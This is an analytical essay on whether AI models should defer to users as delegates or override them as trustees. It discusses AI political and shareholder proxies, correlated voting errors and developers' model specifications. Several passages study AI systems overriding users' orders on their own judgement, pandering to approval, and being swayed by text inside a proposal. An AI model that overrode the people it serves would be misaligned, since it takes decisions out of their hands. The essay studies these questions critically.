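### Who is right when they disagree

Overriding a user can help only when she and the model disagree, so the model's accuracy in those cases matters more than its overall accuracy. Suppose a user faces 100 yes-or-no choices, each with a right answer, and gets 70 of them right. A model gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of hers. They are both right 56 times and both wrong 6 times. Only the model is right 24 times (0.8 × 0.3), and only the user is right 14 times (0.7 × 0.2). They therefore disagree 38 times, and the model is right in 24 of those cases, or 63 per cent.

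A model that is right only 60 per cent of the time does much worse. It alone is right 18 times and she alone is right 28 times, so it is right in 39 per cent of their disagreements. Although this model is better than a coin toss, letting it overrule her would lower her score from 70 to 60.

The case for letting even the better model overrule her is weak. The model would correct 24 of her mistakes and introduce 14 new ones. If a mistake forced on her is twice as bad as one she makes herself, the 14 count as 28 and overriding does more harm than good. With the model's advice, she can do better than either would alone. If she accepts its correction in three quarters of the cases where it is right and one quarter of those where it is wrong, she gains 18 right answers and loses 3.5, for a total of 84.5. She needs some ability to tell good advice from bad, because accepting half of the corrections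 at random would bring her to only 75.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the user and the model may have learned from the same sources. Suppose they share more of their errors and disagree only 20 times. If their overall scores stay the same, the model must be right in 15 of those 20 cases, or 75 per cent. The net gain from always following the model is still 10.

Overall accuracy can also hide the difference between how well a model judges facts and how well it judges what the user wants. Suppose half of a user's choices depend on facts about tax and half on what she wants. She is right about 50 per cent of the tax choices and 90 per cent of the others, while the model is right about 95 per cent and 65 per cent. Overall, she is right 70 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent. But when they disagree about tax, the model is right 95 per cent of the time, and when they disagree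 about what she wants, it is right only 17 per cent of the time. A developer who knew only the averages might let the model overrule her on both.

Nobody knows these figures for most of the choices that concern a trustee, because decisions such as a vote on a pension or a change of career have no established correct answer to check against.

### When inferring a preference beats obeying an order

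A model can also learn what a person wants from a series of orders and depart from an order that doesn't fit. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when this leads to better outcomes. In its mathematical model, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. She gives an order at every step, and the machine decides whether to carry it out. She sometimes makes mistakes, but the worse an order is, the less often she gives it, a pattern known as the Boltzmann rule.

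Suppose someone has an assistant book her train every week, and the trains differ in price and journey time. The assistant infers from her past orders that she values an hour at about £12. This week she orders a train that costs £30 more than a slower one and saves an hour. The assistant concludes that she has misread the timetable and books the cheaper train. If it is right, she is about £18 better off than if it had obeyed.

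Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage:

autonomy advantage = expected value of what the machine does − expected value of what the person ordered

A machine that has the right model of a person and chooses the best action given all her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options. If she ever makes mistakes, it does strictly better. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a machine that inferred preferences obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When the person was more erratic, the machine eventually gained more over simple obedience but took longer to do so, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

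The result depends on which features the machine includes in its model of her preferences. Suppose she chose the expensive train because she has hurt her knee and needs step-free access. The assistant records only price and time, so it treats her choice as an error and books a train she can't board. In the simulations, a machine that lacked relevant features disobeyed more than it should have, and could serve the person worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the machine more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

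A model may even override a request because no preference it can represent would explain it. Suppose a pension can be cut, kept or raised, and the model represents a voter's benefit as rising or falling in proportion to the pension's size. Raising the pension is then best for a voter who likes larger pensions, and cutting it is best for one who dislikes them. Keeping it is never the single best choice, so the model would overrule a voter who asked to keep the present pension because she was content with it.

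Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. A machine that looks for the preferences that best explain a single order should nearly always agree with that order, since some set of preferences usually makes it sensible. The machine obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it could have explained each one taken separately. If it often couldn't, its model is missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this did better than the same method without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

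The trustee prompts in the policy-vote experiment didn't mention religion or moral conviction, which looks like a case of missing features. The mathematics also assumes that disobedience does no harm in itself, and that the person has stable preferences and knows what they are. Infante and colleagues doubt the assumption about preferences. Milli and colleagues think machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

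### Pandering and when the verdict arrives

An adviser who knows better than the people it serves may still tell them what they want to hear. Political scientists call this pandering. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001, quoted in Snyder 2011) say a policymaker panders by choosing a policy that voters think is best for them while knowing that another would be better. Their example is Earl Warren, the governor of California. He had opposed loyalty oaths for university teachers, but seven months later, facing an election in 1950, he proposed an anti-communist oath for all state employees. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath was probably useless.

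*The Politician and the Judge* (2004), by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, shows how an official's choice between a popular action and an unpopular one depends on when voters learn the results. The official knows which action is right. Before the next election, voters find out with probability q whether she chose it. If they find out, they re-elect her only if she chose the right action. Otherwise, they re-elect her only if she chose the popular one.

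Suppose the unpopular action is right, and the official values staying in office three times as much as doing the right thing now. Voters learn the truth in time with probability q. If she panders, she keeps her job only if they don't learn it, so her chance of re-election is 1 − q. If she does what is right, she keeps it only if they do, so her chance is q. Pandering therefore raises her chance of re-election by 1 − 2q, and she panders when 3 × (1 − 2q) is greater than 1, that is, when q is below one third. If q is 10 per cent, she panders, since 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If q is 40 per cent, she does what is right, since 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. An official who cared less about office than about the decision would follow her own judgement whatever the value of q.

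Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to a press release on Newswise, they found that presidents were most likely to take unpopular positions when their approval ratings were well above or well below average, perhaps because they then had less to gain from pleasing voters. Shotts and Scott Ashworth found that an attentive but fallible press can increase pandering, because officials may fear that it will wrongly condemn an unpopular decision.

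For chatbots, q varies widely with the subject. Someone who asks for a computer program can run it before rating the reply, but nobody can check retirement advice so quickly. If approval signals work like elections, training on them should produce sound code, but retirement advice that pleases users whether or not it is sound. This can happen even if the model doesn't seek approval, because the training rewards replies that users approve of.

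Freeing an adviser from the need for approval doesn't always help, however. Maskin and Tirole compare politicians with judges, officials who never face re-election. Suppose public opinion is right 60 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of officials share the public's real interests, and voters learn nothing before the election. Over two decisions, a judge is right 1.6 times on average, compared with 1.4 for a politician who panders before the election and acts freely after it, and 1.2 for direct votes. But if only 55 per cent of officials share the public's interests, the judge's average falls to 1.1 and direct votes are the best of the three. Training a model less on approval carries a similar risk, because its aims may not match the user's. Maskin and Tirole also conclude that officials who answer to nobody should have narrower powers, which seems at least as sensible for models.

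Fox and Shotts, in *Delegates or trustees?* (2009), find that voters encourage politicians to act as trustees when competence matters most to them, and as delegates when shared ideology matters most. Voters are most likely to select for competence when they are fairly sure what politicians want. A user who is unsure of a model's values therefore has a good reason to prefer a delegate, however capable the model is.

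### Which role people say they want

The old American polls mostly favoured delegates, but recent European opinion is evenly divided. *Citizens' Preferences for Representation Styles* (Martini and Marzi, 2026) uses a January 2025 survey of about 15,000 people in eight countries. Respondents were asked whether members of parliament should follow their party's voters or their own judgement when the two conflict. Forty-two per cent leaned towards the delegate and 43 per cent towards the trustee, and the rest chose the midpoint. Belgians leaned most towards the delegate, at 52 per cent, and Britons most towards the trustee, at 56 per cent.

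The British figure is surprising because an earlier YouGov survey found that 63 per cent of Britons thought members of parliament should act on their constituents' wishes even against their own judgement. YouGov asked about a member's constituents, while the other survey asked about a party's voters. YouGov also ran its survey during the Brexit dispute, when many members disagreed with their constituencies about Brexit. In that survey, 78 per cent of Leave voters wanted delegates, compared with 57 per cent of Remain voters.

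People's answers may therefore depend more on whether they trust the judgement in question than on principle. In Martini and Marzi's data, satisfaction with democracy was the factor most strongly associated with wanting a trustee. After allowing for other differences, the most satisfied people scored about one point higher than the least satisfied on a 0–10 scale. Supporters of populist parties leaned towards delegates. These are correlations, and they varied between countries.

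Representatives are much less divided. In a YouGov survey of 100 members of parliament, 80 per cent said they were elected to use their own judgement. Mongrain, Junius and Brack's *As you wish?* found that the vast majority of representatives in 13 countries, even in populist parties, preferred to act as trustees. This leaves citizens who want delegates poorly represented.

People may want something different from AI than from politicians. Most participants in Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions preferred to speak for themselves rather than through an agent, which suggests some reluctance to give an agent even a delegate's role. People can also mistake flattery for objectivity, as many did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a person who asks for candid judgement may still rate it poorly when she gets it. If trust explains the answers about politicians, answers about AI will probably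 depend on what people think of the company behind the model, and could change quickly after a scandal.

A user who asks a model to hold her to her long-term plans has consented to some interference, at least until she changes her mind. Other people's survey answers don't amount to consent from a user who wants a delegate, even if 56 per cent of her compatriots would choose a trustee.

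## What happens when models vote for many people

A model's mistake in deciding how one person votes on a pension measure affects only one ballot, but if a million people use the same model, its mistakes can decide the result. Researchers and companies have nevertheless proposed giving models a part in collective votes, and a few have begun to build the tools.

### Proposals for political proxies

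César Hidalgo, who co-wrote the Brazilian study of policy choices, has proposed what he calls augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a software agent that learns her preferences and represents her in collective decisions, so that the public relies less on elected politicians. No agent in the Brazilian study cast a binding vote.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a more gradual route in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from their book published in AI Frontiers. An assistant would first advise people on candidates, donations and ballot measures. Later it might vote without consulting its user if her past votes and conversations made her position clear, and otherwise ask her. It could also guess her answer to a new question, check the guess with her, and adjust how often it consults her. With this help, people might vote on hundreds of measures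 and choose among several versions of a policy. In the most radical scenario, millions of proxies would debate and vote in one legislature.

These proxies are mainly delegates. Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. A proxy for people not yet born would have to be a trustee, because those people have expressed no preferences to follow. Schneier and Sanders call proxy voting far more speculative than advice, and warn that it will fail if proxies favour the views of the company that built them.

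Some of the first AI delegates may work for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members use digital tokens to vote on rules and spending recorded on a blockchain. Human delegates are already common in DAOs. The political scientist Andrew Hall collected data on 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters, and *Liquid democracy in the wild* reports that members had delegated about 17 per cent of tokens on average. Small holders delegated more often than large ones. The report was published by a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies and pays Hall as a consultant. Hall writes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* that the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for DAOs. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found only isolated research on AI in blockchain governance, and only two of the 13 technical standards written specifically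 for AI agents on Ethereum, a large blockchain, were final.

No public election appears to accept votes from an AI proxy yet, but Hall and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders vote every year on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. A large investment manager may hold shares in thousands of companies, so many managers buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, control about 90 per cent of the market, according to Adams (2026) in *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors*.

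In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management unit cut its ties with proxy advisers. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed source, says the unit planned to use an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ to assist with votes at American companies. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal memo saying that the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, which quotes the memo directly, also says the managers use the tool's data to guide their votes.

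According to these accounts, people still decide how to vote, so Hall overstates the AI's role when he says the bank has deployed AI voting for $7 trillion in assets. The bank does not appear to have published the instructions that Proxy IQ follows or any results from the 2026 season.

After the JPMorgan news, Hall built two systems of his own. The first, based on Claude Opus 4.5, worked from a description of his views on corporate governance. It advised him to reject a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, for much the same reasons he would have given. The second, based on Claude Sonnet 4, worked from instructions that set out ISS's principles. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real shareholder proposals.

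That is at least 32 of the 35 proposals. With so few proposals, 32 matches are consistent with a true agreement rate of anywhere from about 77 to 98 per cent. Hall doesn't report how often ISS supported the proposals in his set, which matters because ISS now opposes most proposals of some kinds. In 2025, ISS recommended voting for only 15 per cent of environmental proposals, according to The Daily Upside. On a set like that, a program that always voted no would agree with ISS 85 per cent of the time.

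Small changes in the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted the agreement rate. Hall also found that text inside a proposal could sway the recommendation. He concludes that an AI adviser doesn't remove ideology from proxy voting, because someone still has to choose the principles it follows. The second system was in effect a delegate for ISS, and its score doesn't measure whether investors want what ISS recommends or benefit from it.

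### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, gives a reason to trust large electorates. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time, because it fails only when at least 51 people make the same mistake. If all 101 instead follow one model that is right 80 per cent of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

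The comparison makes human voters look better than they are, because their mistakes are far from independent. Voters follow parties, read the same newspapers and copy their friends. But there are usually several parties and newspapers, and they push voters toward different views.

For a delegate, an error is a vote that the person would not have cast. Imagine 100,000 voters, of whom 52,000 want a larger state pension and 48,000 don't. If their delegates get one vote in ten wrong at random, 5,200 votes move from yes to no and 4,800 move from no to yes. Yes still wins, by 51,600 to 48,400.

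The result reverses if the delegates make only one kind of mistake. In this case, they misread a tenth of the pension's supporters, who, like the 58-year-old woman, are breaking with a party that opposes it. The same 5,200 votes move from yes to no, but none move back, and the pension loses by 53,200 votes to 46,800. Yet these delegates make about half as many errors as the first group, so they would score higher on individual accuracy, the usual measure for a digital twin.

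Errors cancel only when they fall about equally on both sides. If people used many different delegates, some would probably overstate party loyalty and others understate it. Copies of one model are more likely to err in the same direction.

Trustees have even more room for shared error, because they apply the same beliefs about a policy to everyone. Suppose the pension would leave 45,000 voters better off and 55,000 worse off. A trustee that misjudges one person in ten at random casts 46,000 yes votes, so the measure fails, as it would if everyone voted in their own interest. But a trustee that greatly underestimates the pension's cost may score yes higher than no for nearly everyone, and the measure then passes by a landslide. The near-unanimous trustee votes in the American experiment suggest this risk is realistic.

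A shared mistake can also recur from one vote to the next. If voters misjudge the pension for unrelated reasons, they won't necessarily make similar mistakes when they vote on housing a year later. A model that underestimates the cost of public spending would bias both votes in the same direction.

A model can have this effect by advising voters, without casting any votes itself. Hall imagines 40 per cent of Californian voters using some form of AI help with their ballots in 2028. If 100,000 voters were otherwise evenly split, and the advice moved one in twenty of the 40,000 who used AI from no to yes, yes would win by 52,000 to 48,000.

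Proxy advisers already have concentrated influence over shareholder votes without AI. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS, one such adviser, might move votes by 20 percentage points. ISS supported 61 per cent of environmental proposals in 2024, before its support fell to 15 per cent. Some of the fall may be due to differences in the proposals, but any change in one adviser's policy affects many investors at once. Hall worries that AI will replace two dominant advisers with perhaps three dominant systems, and that campaigners will then focus on those systems rather than on millions of shareholders.

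He wants AI companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks. This would help only if the models also made different mistakes. A conservative and a progressive model trained on the same outdated figures could both misjudge what a pension costs.

### Voting rules that limit the damage

The way votes are combined affects how much harm a biased model can do. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested this on 363 simulated elections in *Generative AI voting* (2024; published in EPJ Data Science in February 2026). Their data came from three American presidential elections and from Aarau, a Swiss town that let residents vote on how to spend part of its budget. They used six language models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. The models received facts about real voters, such as their age, politics and preferred kinds of project, and filled in ballots for them.

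The study compares two kinds of counting rule. The usual rule for such budgets funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The "method of equal shares" divides the budget equally among the voters and lets each person's share pay only for projects she voted for. Suppose 100 residents have £100,000 to spend, and 60 of them support one set of projects while 40 support another. The 60 could spend everything under the usual rule, but they control only £60,000 under equal shares. Even if all 60 let one biased model vote for them, the other 40 residents would still have their £40,000.

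Majumdar and colleagues compared ballots by checking whether the model and the voter preferred the same option in pairs of options. The match was 84.5 per cent for the presidential elections, 28 per cent for a survey with five projects, and under 6 per cent for the real vote in Aarau, which had 33 projects. By a rough calculation, if a voter and a model each picked three of 33 projects at random, the model would match about 8.5 per cent of the voter's pairs, so the models' ballots in Aarau seem to have been no better than guesses.

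The winning projects matched much better. Under equal shares and a second proportional rule, the overlap with the real winners averaged about 70 per cent, 31.6 per cent higher than under the usual rule. Proportional rules tend to fund more projects, which makes overlap more likely, but the advantage was still 22.8 per cent when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

If the individual ballots were so poor, accurate representation can't explain why the results held up. Majumdar and colleagues offer a better explanation: cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so the same ones tend to win whoever votes. When they removed 80 per cent of the voters, 84 per cent of the winners stayed the same. This stability is useful protection against a biased model, but it also makes matching winners weak evidence that the model represented anyone. The protection doesn't extend to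 yes-or-no referendums, because there is no budget to divide.

The researchers also tested whether AI ballots could make up for low turnout. They started with 252 voters, removed those with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions, and replaced some of the missing ballots with AI ones. They then measured how much of the lost agreement with the full-turnout result the AI ballots restored. For instance, if agreement fell from 100 to 80 per cent and the AI ballots raised it to 90, they had recovered half of the loss.

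When AI cast ballots for 94 of 126 uninterested voters, the recovery under the method of equal shares was up to 50 per cent higher than when the researchers removed and replaced voters at random. This advantage was less than one extra project on average. The "abstainers" had all actually voted, since the researchers needed their ballots for comparison, and people who stay at home may be harder to predict.

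### Stand-ins in a group discussion

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied groups that write a joint statement instead of voting. In each group, three to five people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The mediator is part of a project called the Habermas Machine. Low and colleagues note that people in a large British study preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators.

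The researchers at Google DeepMind used models to replace only the participants' criticism of the drafts. They fine-tuned two models on 1,332 of these discussions to write what each participant would have written, given the question, the participant's opinion and the draft. They tested the models on 330 other discussions with different people. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one man had accepted the tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model agreed with the draft and raised the same worry. The smaller one only praised the draft for capturing the issue well.

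Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative should lead to an outcome worth as much to a person as the one she would have brought about herself, even if it doesn't copy her words. They estimated that worth with another model, which predicted how far each participant would agree with the final statement. When fine-tuned models stood in for participants, predicted agreement fell little or not at all, even when they replaced the whole group. Models without fine-tuning lowered it significantly. No participants judged the statements produced with stand-ins. The researchers say they built the stand-ins to simulate decisions, not to replace the people accountable for them.

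Replacing one person made less difference than replacing everyone, partly because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. This shows a weakness in the standard, which counts a stand-in as faithful if the outcome stays the same. If the mediator ignores a woman's objection, her stand-in meets the standard whether it repeats the objection, garbles it or leaves it out. She would probably disagree that a stand-in that garbled or omitted her objection was faithful, and the rest of the group might too if they needed to hear it.

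### The democratic objection

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object even to AI representatives that predict accurately. They list six things that make democratic decisions valuable: citizens have equal standing, they authorise the power that others hold over them, they take part in public life, losers have reason to accept the result, people change their minds by dealing with one another, and a group can know more than its members. If a model correctly predicts the woman's pension vote, she keeps her influence on the count, but Lazar and Manuali think much of what they list is still missing.

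Someone who delegates politics to a program doesn't practise being a citizen. The program also works from the preferences she already has, so she and the younger worker who would pay for her pension never hear from each other. The group may also know less, because political argument brings out facts and new ideas that no survey of existing opinions contains. Lazar and Manuali doubt that the reasoning of AI proxies would vary as much as that of the people they represent.

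They also ask why the losing side should accept a result it can't inspect. This is a strong objection to an AI mediator that produces the outcome itself. It is weaker against proxies, since anyone can still count their votes, although the losing side might reasonably ask how the models chose those votes.

The main reply is that real voting often falls short of these values too. California's ballot in November 2024 had ten statewide propositions, and the official guide ran to 128 pages. Hall says most voters he knows study the main contests, then guess or leave the rest blank. Schneier and Sanders add that turnout is often lower among poorer people, so equal access to proxies could make political influence more equal. If the woman would have left the pension question blank, a proxy takes no deliberation away from her. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent voters badly and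 that proxies might follow voters' wishes more faithfully. They say the experiment is worth running.

The reply is strongest for people who want to vote but face some obstacle. Majumdar and colleagues limit their case to these people, because abstaining can also be a deliberate choice, which a proxy would override by voting anyway. The reply is weaker for people who already vote carefully, since they could use the proxy too. Suppose proxies voted for 300 people who would have stayed at home, while 100 others stopped reading the guide because a proxy would vote for them. Turnout would rise, but fewer people would have thought about the question. No one seems to have measured the size of either effect.

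Low turnout and poor information also call for different kinds of proxy. A delegate can vote on behalf of someone who didn't get to the polls, but if she knows nothing about pensions, it has little besides her party to base her vote on. A trustee can use what the model has learned about pensions, but it would use the same beliefs for every uninformed voter, and if those beliefs were wrong, all of their votes could be wrong.

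## Designs that combine the two roles

A model can be part delegate and part trustee, deferring to its user on some matters and using its own judgement on others. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that bear on when a model should do each.

### What developers tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. The revision groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. It also ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of any company that has built a product on the model, then the user's. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives those companies broad latitude, on the theory that companies that restrict users too tightly will be less competitive.

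A model that follows these rules is a delegate with several principals, and the user ranks last among them. If the payroll clerk's council had bought a chatbot for its staff and told it to discuss only payroll, the chatbot would probably not write his resignation letter.

OpenAI does not want its models to be trustees for society. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them. So when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it without requiring the user to justify the business.

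The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is more direct about trustees who serve a single person. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the central passage. In it, OpenAI warns against models that only follow instructions literally or chase immediate approval, and equally against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that the user could regret an angry email and help him think it over, but it may not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

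| Subject | What OpenAI wants its models to do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Follow the user's instructions within the limits that OpenAI and the product's developer set | Delegate |
| Long-term well-being | Raise likely regrets, but leave the decision to the user | Mixed |
| Sycophancy | Stay truthful and objective unless the user explicitly asks for another stance | Mixed |
| Reliance | Serve the user's benefit, not revenue or time on the site that does her no good (as of March 2026) | Trustee |
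| Contested politics | Cover the issue even-handedly unless the user explicitly asks for one perspective | Mixed |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Apply extra safeguards suited to their age | Trustee |

The safeguards for teenagers date from December 2025, when OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) based them on developmental science.

In one of the new examples, a user who once mentioned that she is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling on government agencies. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model reports what the ruling's supporters and critics argue, and rejects one in which it attacks the court's conservative majority. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may ask for a perspective, but that the model must not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The 58-year-old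 woman would therefore get a balanced account of the pension measure despite her remark about her party, unless she asked for the party's case. OpenAI is less strict about other preferences. A model comparing job offers may use a priority that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets her correct it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is harder to classify this way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that it is also a written set of principles, but Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. A model trained to have good character must work out for itself how a good adviser would treat the clerk. This gives it more of a trustee's discretion, although someone of good character might also be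 very reluctant to overrule the clerk.

### Whether models follow the rules

Published rules describe what a developer intends, and OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six companies, all now old, on 2,360 prompts generated from developers' published rules, with language models judging the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent. Because the two companies' rules differ, the five-point gap is weak evidence of which model behaved better. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on advice in regulated fields, which are among the areas where a bad trustee could do most damage. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

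*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite, released in March 2026. The company reports that compliance has improved broadly from one model to the next, but admits that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that every developer with published rules should report how it gets models to follow them and how well that works. Such reports would still leave out what happened to the user, who can get bad advice from a reply that complies with every rule on well-being.

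### Advice followed by obedience

OpenAI's rule on regret amounts to a simple design in which the model advises the user and then does as it is told. Suppose the clerk opens a chatbot late on Sunday night and asks for a resignation letter that tells his manager exactly what he thinks of him. The manager humiliated him in front of the office on Friday. Some weeks ago the clerk gave the chatbot his contract, which mentions the long-service award. A strict delegate would write the letter at once, while a strict trustee might refuse or write something milder.

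Under this design, the model tells the user about the award and adds that his manager may have to write him a reference. It offers to keep the letter as a draft until morning. If he still wants it, the model writes it as angrily as he asked.

The difficulty is deciding what deserves a warning, because people stop reading a model that warns them about everything. Let p be the chance that the user is about to make a mistake by his own standards, s the chance that a warning would change his mind, L what the mistake would cost him, and c the cost of interrupting him. A warning is worthwhile if:

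p × s × L > c

Suppose the award is worth £14,000, there is a one in five chance that he has overlooked it, and half of the people who overlook it would wait once they knew. The warning is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £14,000 = £1,400, far more than the half-minute he spends reading it. A lecture on the risks of self-employment is worth almost nothing, because he has thought about them for years and s is close to zero. Repeating the warning is also worth little, because he has already taken it into account. The inequality therefore supports a single short warning. Its inputs are guesses, though, and a developer who fears bad publicity more than boring people will set p too high.

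Obeying the user also becomes riskier when the model can send the letter as well as write it. OpenAI's guidance on side effects favours reversible actions, which is a reason to wait until morning. But since October users have been able to explicitly override that guidance, so the clerk can order the model to send the letter now.

The clerk might have foreseen this and told the model a month ago never to let him resign on a Sunday night. OpenAI lets later instructions override earlier ones. As Mowshowitz describes the rule, if a user has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and then asks for a cake, the model will check with him first, but if he says he wants the cake despite the ban, the model will order it. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making such a ban inconvenient to lift. A one-night delay that the clerk chose himself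 seems a fair compromise, because it gives some weight to what he decided when calm and still leaves him free to resign by Monday lunchtime.

### A mode the user chooses

Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary chatbot as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising, and add an optional mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. The user picks one of three roles. A concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges them.

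As a concierge, the model writes the clerk's letter and says little else. As a collaborator, it asks what he wants the letter to achieve. If he wants the council to know how his manager behaves, a formal complaint might do more than an insult, and they could draft both. As a coach, it reminds him that he once said he wanted a year's savings before opening a workshop. He has saved eight months' worth, and the award would take him past a year. Anderson and colleagues want such objections to be brief, free of moralising, and tied to the user's own goals or to evidence. The clerk can overrule the coach, change the goal, or switch to the concierge to get his letter.

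A coach should also notice patterns that appear only across several exchanges. If this is the fifth Sunday the clerk has asked for such a letter, the model can point this out and ask whether he would like to talk about the job instead. In more serious cases, such as growing distress or lost sleep, it should move gradually from a gentle suggestion to an open challenge, and then to recommending help from other people.

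A developer could try to get all this by instructing the model to act as a coach, without new training. Anderson and colleagues doubt this would last, because a model trained for approval would keep drifting back towards agreeing with users. They want training to treat helpfulness, truthfulness, support and the user's agency as separate targets, and to weight them according to the chosen role. The developer would publish what each mode aims for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

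No trial has yet shown that a coach trained as proposed leaves people better off. The right role can also change during a conversation. The clerk might pick the concierge to tidy up his formatting and then mention that he hasn't slept since Friday. If the model stayed in that role, it would overlook the more serious problem, but switching roles without asking would take away the choice it had offered him.

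A more basic objection is that the people who most need such a mode may never turn it on. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described a flattering model as fair, and people who believe they already get honest advice have no reason to look for a setting that provides it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users often act rashly, and that 10 per cent of them turn the mode on, compared with 30 per cent of the other 800. Only 20 of the mode's 260 users would then be rash, and 180 rash users would be without it.

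Self-selection would also make the mode look more effective than it is. If rash users regret half of their big decisions and other users regret a tenth, the mode's users would regret 13 per cent on average, compared with 20 per cent for everyone else, even if the mode had no effect. To find out whether the mode works, a developer would have to offer it to a random half of users and compare everyone in that half, including those who declined it, with everyone in the other half.

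Making the coach the default would reach more of the 180, since people often leave settings alone, but it would give them a trustee they had not asked for. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it, and concede that even an optional mode can steer people through its labels and defaults. A better design would make candour the default and keep the challenges optional. A chatbot could then mention the award or withhold praise from a bad plan without permission, but it should have permission before it spends a conversation trying to change someone's mind. To reach people who never open a settings menu, the model could also offer the coach when it matters, such as when the clerk asks for his second angry letter.

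### Judgement on facts, deference on values

Another way to combine the roles is for the model to use its own judgement on the questions of fact in each request and leave the questions of value to the user. The clerk's letter raises both. He will lose the award if he leaves before it falls due, and the model should say so firmly even if he insists otherwise. If he writes that he has worked there for twelve years, it should correct the figure to eleven. But he decides whether the satisfaction of telling his manager the truth is worth £14,000, so the model writes the insults as he wants them.

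OpenAI says it draws the line there because an intelligent model often needs few detailed rules in subjects with an objective measure of success, such as mathematics, but intelligence alone "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics.

Dividing decisions between the user and the model could bring a large gain. In the earlier example, half of the user's choices depend on tax and half on what she wants. She is right 70 per cent of the time on her own and 80 per cent if she always follows the model. If the model decides the tax questions and she decides the others, the figure rises to 92.5 per cent. It falls by 3.5 points for every 10 per cent of questions assigned to the wrong party, so dividing the questions is better than always following the model if fewer than about 36 per cent are misassigned.

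But someone has to decide which questions are settled, and in politics that is most of what people dispute. Fulay and colleagues sorted the questions themselves for their experiment. A company could do the same, but whoever declares a question settled denies one side a hearing. If public disagreement were enough to make a question contested, a well-funded campaign could get a fact treated as opinion by persuading enough people to doubt it. Leaving the decision to experts has the opposite problem, because their agreement about a tariff's effects would then seem to settle how the factory worker should vote as well.

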